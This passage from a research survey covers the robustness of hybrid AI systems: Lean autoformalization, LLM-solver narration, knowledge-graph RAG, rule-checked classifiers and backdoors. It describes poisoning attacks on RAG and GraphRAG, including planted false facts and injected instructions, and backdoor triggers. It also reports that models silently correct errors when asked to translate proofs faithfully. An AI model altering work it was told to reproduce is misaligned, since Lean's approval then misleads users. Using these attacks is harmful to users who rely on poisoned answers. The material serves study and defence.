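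The Lean proof can also differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. For example, a lemma in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of one function to bound the derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean code uses five. Bastounis et al. accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but object that it doesn't verify the written argument.

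### Paraphrased problems

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi measured how much wording matters when a model translates both a theorem and its proof into Lean. They took 744 mathematics problems with proofs and had two language models each paraphrase every one in two styles. They then gave the originals and paraphrases, 3,720 inputs in total, to seven models. A translation counted as correct only if Lean accepted it and a language model judged that both the statement and the proof matched the English.

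Scores were low and changed with the style. On the 244 problems from miniF2F, a set of competition and course exercises, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B got 1.2% (3 problems) right in the original wording and 12.7% (31 problems) in one of the paraphrases, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. ProofBridge, a model built for this task, scored 4.1 points higher than Gemini on the originals but lower on all four paraphrases. Those gaps are less certain, because 4.1 points is only ten problems and each model had one try per input. When Gui and colleagues took eight outputs per input, the style still had a small but consistent effect.

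The 2025 study *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* also found changes in both directions. The table shows how often a model's first Lean translation compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well-formed.

| Translating model | Original wording | Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | Paraphrased by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.70% | 7.27% | 7.00% |
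| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.46% | 45.28% | 47.16% |

The paraphrasing models worked from the formal statements rather than the original English, so their wording may have been closer to Lean, which could explain Claude's gains. The study also measured word overlap with a reference translation, but neither overlap nor successful compilation shows that a translation is correct. For example, the version of the inequality with 1 ≤ a and 1 ≤ b would compile and differs from the faithful one by only two characters.

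### Errors that disappear in translation

A model that proves a theorem in its own way defeats the purpose of checking a student's proof or a model's chain of thought, though this is no problem for someone who only wants the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof, so Lean's approval would have misled a user who took it as a verdict on the original argument.

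Gui and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 2,637 inputs with one small edit each. They might change 14 to 16 in a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14. A faithful translation would keep the false step, and Lean could catch it. Other edits reversed a symbol, such as ≤, or deleted the justification for a step but kept its result. The table gives the percentage of translations that preserved an edit to the proof, on the miniF2F problems. It leaves out translations that matched neither the edited text nor the original.

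| Model | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3 | 3.6 | 42.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3 | 8.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3 | 7.9 | 25.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1 | 2.6 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| ProofBridge | 39.4 | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| ProofFlow | 32.6 | 27.0 | 28.6 |

In the remaining cases, the models restored the original number or symbol or filled in the missing reasoning. Even ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems designed to translate proofs, undid most edits. In one problem, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge changed it back to 2². The smallest Kimina model's 42.6% is misleading, because about two thirds of those translations contained an empty proof.

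Jia and Liang would call this overstability, since the models ignored changes that mattered. But the instructions may have encouraged it, because Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles. A proof with a false step usually won't compile, so a model often couldn't both preserve the error and follow the instructions. Models more often followed edits to the theorem statement, where ProofBridge preserved 78.6% of changed numbers, though Gemini preserved only 22.8%.

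Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, avoided this conflict by asking for formal statements without proofs. They used 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as correct:

1. A model translates a correct step into a Lean statement.
2. A language model alters the step to make it false, and the first model translates the altered version too.
3. An automatic prover looks for a proof of each statement and of its opposite.

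If the prover finds a proof of the altered step's translation, the model has silently corrected the error. Lean checks the proof, so this conclusion doesn't rest on a judge's opinion of the translation. It does require the altered step to be false, and three language models judged 97.8% of the altered steps to be false. The prover sometimes fails to find a proof, so the measured rate of silent correction is a lower bound.

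A silent correction does not always restore the original step. In one altered example, the premises included 3ˣ = 5, and the translating model, Kimina, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the premises contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them, including the false one. For the unaltered step, Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number.

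All four models fine-tuned for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which was the best at keeping true steps true, did so most often. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so less often. Gemini probably did better on FaithformBench than in Gui and colleagues' test because of context. Gui and colleagues gave it a whole proof with a single edit, so the surrounding text still pointed to the original value. In FaithformBench, it received one step at a time and didn't have to produce a working proof.

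### From an exact result to a sentence

Another error can enter after the check, when a language model reports the result in words. Suppose an engineer asks whether a program meets its specification and the solver returns "unsat", meaning that it does. The model could misread "unsat" as a failure and report that the program does not meet its specification. The solver's certificate does not rule out this error, because it covers only the formula and the verdict.

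In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five open models verdicts on small logic problems and had them report the conclusions. Without interference, four models reported every verdict correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed 4 of 240. Misleading text beside the verdict caused many more reversals, including some in answers that still quoted the verdict correctly. All five models are small, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

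For yes-or-no questions, the remedy is to leave the model out of this step. A fixed rule can turn "unsat" into "the program meets its specification", and the model can add an explanation underneath. Theorems are harder to report because no fixed rule turns a formal statement into a good summary. For example, someone might wrongly describe VP ≠ VNP as a proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it doesn't prove this, because ordinary computation may be much more powerful than the additions and multiplications that the theorem covers. Lean can't catch that mistake because the summary isn't part of the proof.

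### Which tasks have a check

This design suits tasks where someone can state exactly what counts as success. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, though some precise claims are awkward to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a calculation made of simple operations on bits. Any expert can see that it runs in polynomial time, but proving this in Lean is very complicated.

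A proof checker can also check code that comes with a specification, but the specification can be too easy to satisfy, just as a theorem can be too easy to prove. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Huang and Deng cite recent work in which models often wrote correct code but a specification that didn't match what the user wanted.

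Most open questions in ordinary language, such as whether a patient should stay at home or what a contract's author meant, have no formal statement to check. A person could write down some premises and have Lean confirm that an answer follows from them, but Lean can't confirm that the premises are true or that none is missing. For example, it could have verified that MYCIN's rules recommend tetracycline for cholera, but not that the rules left out the fluids the patient also needs.

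## Hybrids that use knowledge graphs or rules

In some hybrids, a neural network produces the answer but is given outside knowledge. This knowledge may be facts from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them, or rules about which of the network's outputs can be true together. The aim resembles Cyc's, with a neural network in place of the inference engine. Unlike a solver, which works out the answer itself, a knowledge graph only provides facts that the network may or may not use, and many rules only make some answers less likely.

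### From a question to a path of facts

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, follow a question about Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, through a system called RoG. The question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed her to a government position. RoG answers it from a graph called Freebase:

1. The system finds the entity that the question mentions, Michelle Bachelet, in the graph.
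2. A language model trained on the graph proposes a chain of relations that should lead to the answer. Here the chain runs from a person to a nationality, then from a country to a language.
3. A program follows the chain through the graph and retrieves the path Michelle Bachelet → Chile → Spanish.
4. The language model receives the question and the path as text, and answers "Spanish".

The chain substitutes her nationality for the country that appointed her, which would fail for an official who serves abroad. The answer is also incomplete, since the benchmark lists four other languages, including Rapa Nui.

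G-Retriever retrieves facts by turning the question and the graph's entities and relations into vectors and taking the closest matches. SubgraphRAG instead has a small network score each fact separately. GCR lists every path up to a fixed length from the starting entity and stops the language model from writing any path not on the list.

A misspelt name could make the first step fail, because "Bachlet" may match no entity, just as "dgo" matched no symbol in the rule base. The benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used don't test this, since every question comes with the part of the graph around the correct entity.

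### Whether the model uses the facts

Early hybrids scored higher with a knowledge graph than without one, and researchers generally assumed that the models reasoned over the graph's facts as a person would. Raman, Chan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), using two models that paired BERT with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. For each possible answer to a question, BERT turned the text into one vector and a second network turned the relevant part of the graph into another. A classifier then scored the two vectors together.

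The team trained each model with the original graph, froze it, and altered the graph before testing. One alteration replaced each relation with the least plausible one available, and another deleted all but ten of the graph's facts. For a third, a program learned which false relations to insert and was rewarded for keeping the model accurate. In a separate test, the team kept the graph but replaced its vector with zeros. The table gives percentage accuracy for one of the models, MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

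| Knowledge available to the model | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (BERT alone) | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| Original graph | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| Implausible relations | 67.6 | 52.2 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 |
| Learned false relations | 67.7 | 55.5 |
| Zeros in place of the graph's vector | 66.4 | 54.0 |

On OpenBookQA, the true graph produced a six-point gain, and a false graph helped almost as much. Even a vector of zeros, which contains no facts, kept 4.4 of the six points. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than the facts, perhaps from how training with the second network changed the rest of the model. A robustness score would be misleading here, because corrupting a knowledge store has no effect on a model that doesn't use it.

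On CommonsenseQA, deleting or falsifying the facts removed the whole gain, so the model depended on the graph. This may be because the questions come from ConceptNet. The learned alteration kept just over half of the gain, but that is weaker evidence that the facts don't matter, because the program was rewarded for accuracy and may have left useful information in the graph in a form that people can't read.

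Raman and colleagues also tested systems that recommend films and music. Swapping relations between facts left one film recommender's score unchanged at 97.46. Deleting almost all the facts lowered the score to 90.22, below the 91.30 the model achieved with no graph. The model apparently used information about which items were connected, but not about how they were connected.

Newer systems put the retrieved facts into a language model's prompt as text. These models do use the facts, since false ones change their answers.

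### False facts in the graph

For each question, Zhao and colleagues added at most 20 false facts to a part of the graph that held about 4,200 facts on average. They chose plausible wrong answers without using the correct ones, and added facts that seemed to lead to those wrong answers. In the Bachelet example, they added that Italian is a language of Chile and that Bachelet's country of nationality is Germany. RoG then answered "Italian", "German", "French" and "Spanish".

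On WebQSP, one of the two benchmarks, the share of RoG's answer lists that were exactly right fell from 45.8% to 8.9%. Twenty random false facts per question lowered it only to 40.9%. However, much of the damage was wrong answers added to right ones, so the share of lists with at least one right answer fell only from 85.9% to 75.6%.

Retrieval was the weaker stage in RoG and SubgraphRAG, the two systems examined stage by stage. It returned at least one planted fact for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the language model rejected some of these facts. On the harder benchmark, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one.

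The attack harmed GCR much less than RoG. GCR's F1 score, which combines the correctness and completeness of the answers, fell by 10% on WebQSP, compared with 46% for RoG. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR benefits from having a general-purpose language model choose the final answer. But when they gave RoG's retrieved facts to the same model, GPT-3.5, the F1 score still fell by 36%, so most of GCR's advantage probably comes from an earlier step. The attack also used RoG's language model to predict which chains of relations a system would follow, which may have made RoG look unusually weak.

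Unlike typos and paraphrases, planted facts test a system's reliance on its source more than its sensitivity to wording. A person who relied on the same graph might also conclude that Chileans speak Italian, and a sound inference engine would. A language model has an advantage over the inference engine because its training may lead it to reject a planted fact.

### Graphs that a language model builds

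Microsoft's GraphRAG uses a language model to build the graph from ordinary documents. A program cuts the text into chunks, and the model lists the entities and relations in each. The program merges the lists and groups closely connected entities, and the model summarises each group. To answer a question, the system retrieves the relevant summaries and answers from them. Small changes in wording matter again here, because the graph depends on what the model extracts from the text.

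In August 2025, Wen, Chen and colleagues reported in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* that they had changed 60 of the 134,072 words (0.045%) in a document made from Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War. The edits weakened pronouns and other expressions that show when two passages concern the same person or thing. GraphRAG then created several entries in its knowledge graph for what had been a single entity, which broke the paths between facts. Only 28% of the original relations survived. Accuracy on questions that combine information from several passages fell from 95% to 50%, and a similar system, LightRAG, fell from 90% to 45%. Synonym swaps in the style of TextFooler lowered both systems' accuracy only to 85%.

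The test was small, with 20 to 30 questions per document. All the main accuracy figures are multiples of 5, which would fit a set of 20. Even with only 20 questions, a drop from 19 correct answers to 10 is too large to attribute to chance. It is less certain that the edits preserved the meaning. The language model that wrote them was instructed to preserve it, but some edits made references deliberately vaguer, which might also leave a human reader unsure who did what. Some of the lost relations may also reflect ordinary variation, since a model can extract different relations each time it is run on the same text.

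A second attack by Wen and colleagues targeted particular questions about *The Little Prince* and produced the intended wrong answer 93.1% of the time. It changed an average of 155 words, though the paper reports the minimum, 48, alongside the success rate. Software that looks for suspicious passages missed most of the edits in both attacks.

Building a graph gives some protection against attacks aimed at plain text. Chen, Li and colleagues (*KEPo*, 2026) tested an older attack called PoisonedRAG, which adds misleading passages to a collection of documents. The attack produced the attacker's answer 79.8% of the time when a system retrieved passages directly. Against GraphRAG, it succeeded 40.1% of the time when the system searched for individual entities and 10.7% when it searched the group summaries. Passages with few links to the rest of the graph rank low in the search, and a planted instruction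 to ignore earlier text contains no meaningful entities or relations for the model to extract.

Much of this protection disappeared when Chen and colleagues wrote passages that presented the false claim as a recent development of a true fact. Attack success rates rose to 73.1% and 33.1%. Three standard defences, including rewording the user's question, lowered success by less than one percentage point. However, believing such a passage isn't always a mistake, since facts change and a useful store of knowledge has to accept updates.

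When people write a knowledge graph by hand, rewording a source document doesn't change the graph until someone edits an entry, and anyone can inspect the entries one by one. People can still enter false facts or leave out true ones, and some graphs, such as Wikidata, accept edits from the public. Zhao and colleagues also warn that organisations' internal graphs contain errors when software extracts some of the facts.

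### Rules as a cross-check on a classifier

Rules that relate the outputs of several networks can expose one network's mistakes. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to road signs in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. A stop sign is an octagon, so if a classifier labels a rectangular sign as a stop sign, a separate shape detector can reveal the conflict.

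The system combines the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the sign is a stop sign divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose someone has put stickers on a real stop sign and fooled the main classifier, which contributes −1. An octagon detector and a detector for the word "STOP" contribute +1.5 each:

−1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 2

The probability of a stop sign is then 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, so the system gives the right answer. If the stickers also fool the word detector, the sum becomes −1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the probability falls to 0.27.

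The system learns the size of each contribution from data, so a more reliable detector gets more weight. A rule can also work in only one direction. "Every stop sign is an octagon" lowers the score for "stop sign" if the detector finds no octagon, but doesn't raise it if the detector finds one, because the rule allows other signs to be octagons too. The equal and opposite scores in the example would come from a rule that holds in both directions.

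Gürel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a system is more accurate than its main classifier. In a simple case, it has n detectors that can confirm a label and n that can rule it out. Let α be how often a detector gives the evidence it should, and ε how often it gives that evidence when it shouldn't. The system's accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 5, this is about 97%, even if the attack fools the main classifier every time.

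The proof assumes that the networks err independently given the type of sign and whether it is under attack. Stickers that both confuse the main classifier and hide the word "STOP" would violate this assumption, and an attacker who knows about the detectors has good reason to look for them.

In tests with stickers on stop signs, the rules raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. These figures probably rest on only 40 images, since all the accuracies in that test are multiples of 2.5%. A classifier trained to resist this kind of attack reached 90% without the rules and 100% with them. Against changes spread over the whole image, the rules raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% at a moderate strength, but only from 3.6% to 26.1% at the highest. In all these tests, the attacker optimised the changes to fool the main classifier and not the detectors, so the rules would probably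 be less effective against a better-informed attacker.

### A guarantee for text, and what it assumes

In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how far the final probability can move if no detector's output moves by more than a stated amount. This guarantee doesn't require the detectors' errors to be independent. The calculation is intractable for rule networks in general, but they found workable methods for some types.

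In one of their tests, the system extracted information about share prices from news articles, with a rule that the prices given for different times must agree with the reported change. For example, if an article gives a price of $10 on Monday and $12 on Tuesday, the system should not also conclude that the price fell. Certified robustness, which counts only answers that provably withstand the attack, reached almost 100% even with every detector under attack, as long as the attack changed no detector's confidence by more than 0.5.

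The guarantee's limit is on changes in the detectors' confidence, not in the words, so users can't work out from it how many typos the system will tolerate. In some classifiers, changing a single letter can exceed the limit, as when Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP". Yang and colleagues rely on separate methods to limit how much a change in the input can affect each detector's confidence.

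*R²-Guard* (2024) uses similar rules to moderate text. Detectors score a message for categories such as self-harm and sexual content, and weighted rules combine the scores into a probability that the message is unsafe. Other rules link the categories, so evidence for one can raise the probability of another. Developers can add a category by editing the rules. But if the detectors all read the same message, a misspelling or decorative lettering that causes one detector to miss a word may cause the others to miss it too, whereas an octagon detector can still use a stop sign's outline when stickers cover the word.

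### Hidden triggers and impossible answers

An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a hidden trigger, such as a small image patch that makes a network give a wrong answer the attacker chose. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (September 2026), Corallo, Conti and colleagues tested whether a logic layer prevents such attacks. They used DeepProbLog, in which a network recognises concepts in an image and a logic program derives the answer from them. The program gives zero probability to any answer the rules exclude, so it is stricter than the weighted rules for road signs.

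In one task, the network reads a handwritten digit and the program multiplies it by a known number from 0 to 9. In another, the network identifies an item of clothing, which must suit the same season as a known second item and be worn on a different part of the body. A third task derives driving actions from a traffic scene. The attacker puts the trigger on a tenth of the training images and changes their labels, but can't alter the known number, the second item or the program. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a visible patch produced the attacker's answer, with and without the logic layer, and the highest percentage that the rules allow.

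| Attacker's chosen answer | Highest rate allowed | Network alone | Network with logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: 0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Multiplication: 24 | 10.2 | 80.7 | 10.0 |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0 | 59.9 | 0 |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 60.5 | 99.4 | 58.8 |
| Driving: go forward | 100 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Driving: go forward and stop | 0 | 99.7 | 0 |

These limits follow from the program's rules. An attacker who wants the answer 24 could use the trigger to make the network read every digit as 3, but the program then returns 24 only when the known number is 8, about one time in ten. An attack aimed at 13 always fails, because no digit multiplied by a number from 0 to 9 gives 13. An attack aimed at 0 can make the network read every digit as 0. The product is then 0 whatever the known number is, so the logic layer offers no protection. Corallo and colleagues can calculate these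 limits before any training, but they assume that the trigger makes the network recognise the same concept every time.

The logic layer did not stop the network from learning the trigger. The vectors for images with the trigger formed a separate cluster even when only 1% of the training images contained it. The layer gave little protection in most tasks when the attacker trained the network to shift every answer to a different valid one. On an addition task, the patch caused errors in 98.4% of cases without the layer and 92.6% with it, and another trigger worked better with the layer than without it. The main exception was multiplication, where the layer cut one trigger's success rate from 83.3% to 0.6%. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible products, which made it harder for the network to learn a shift that the rules allowed.

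These experiments used only images, but the same limit should apply to text. If a moderation system's rules allow a message to be either safe or unsafe, they can't exclude the wrong verdict unless something the attacker can't control narrows the choice, as the known number does in the multiplication task.
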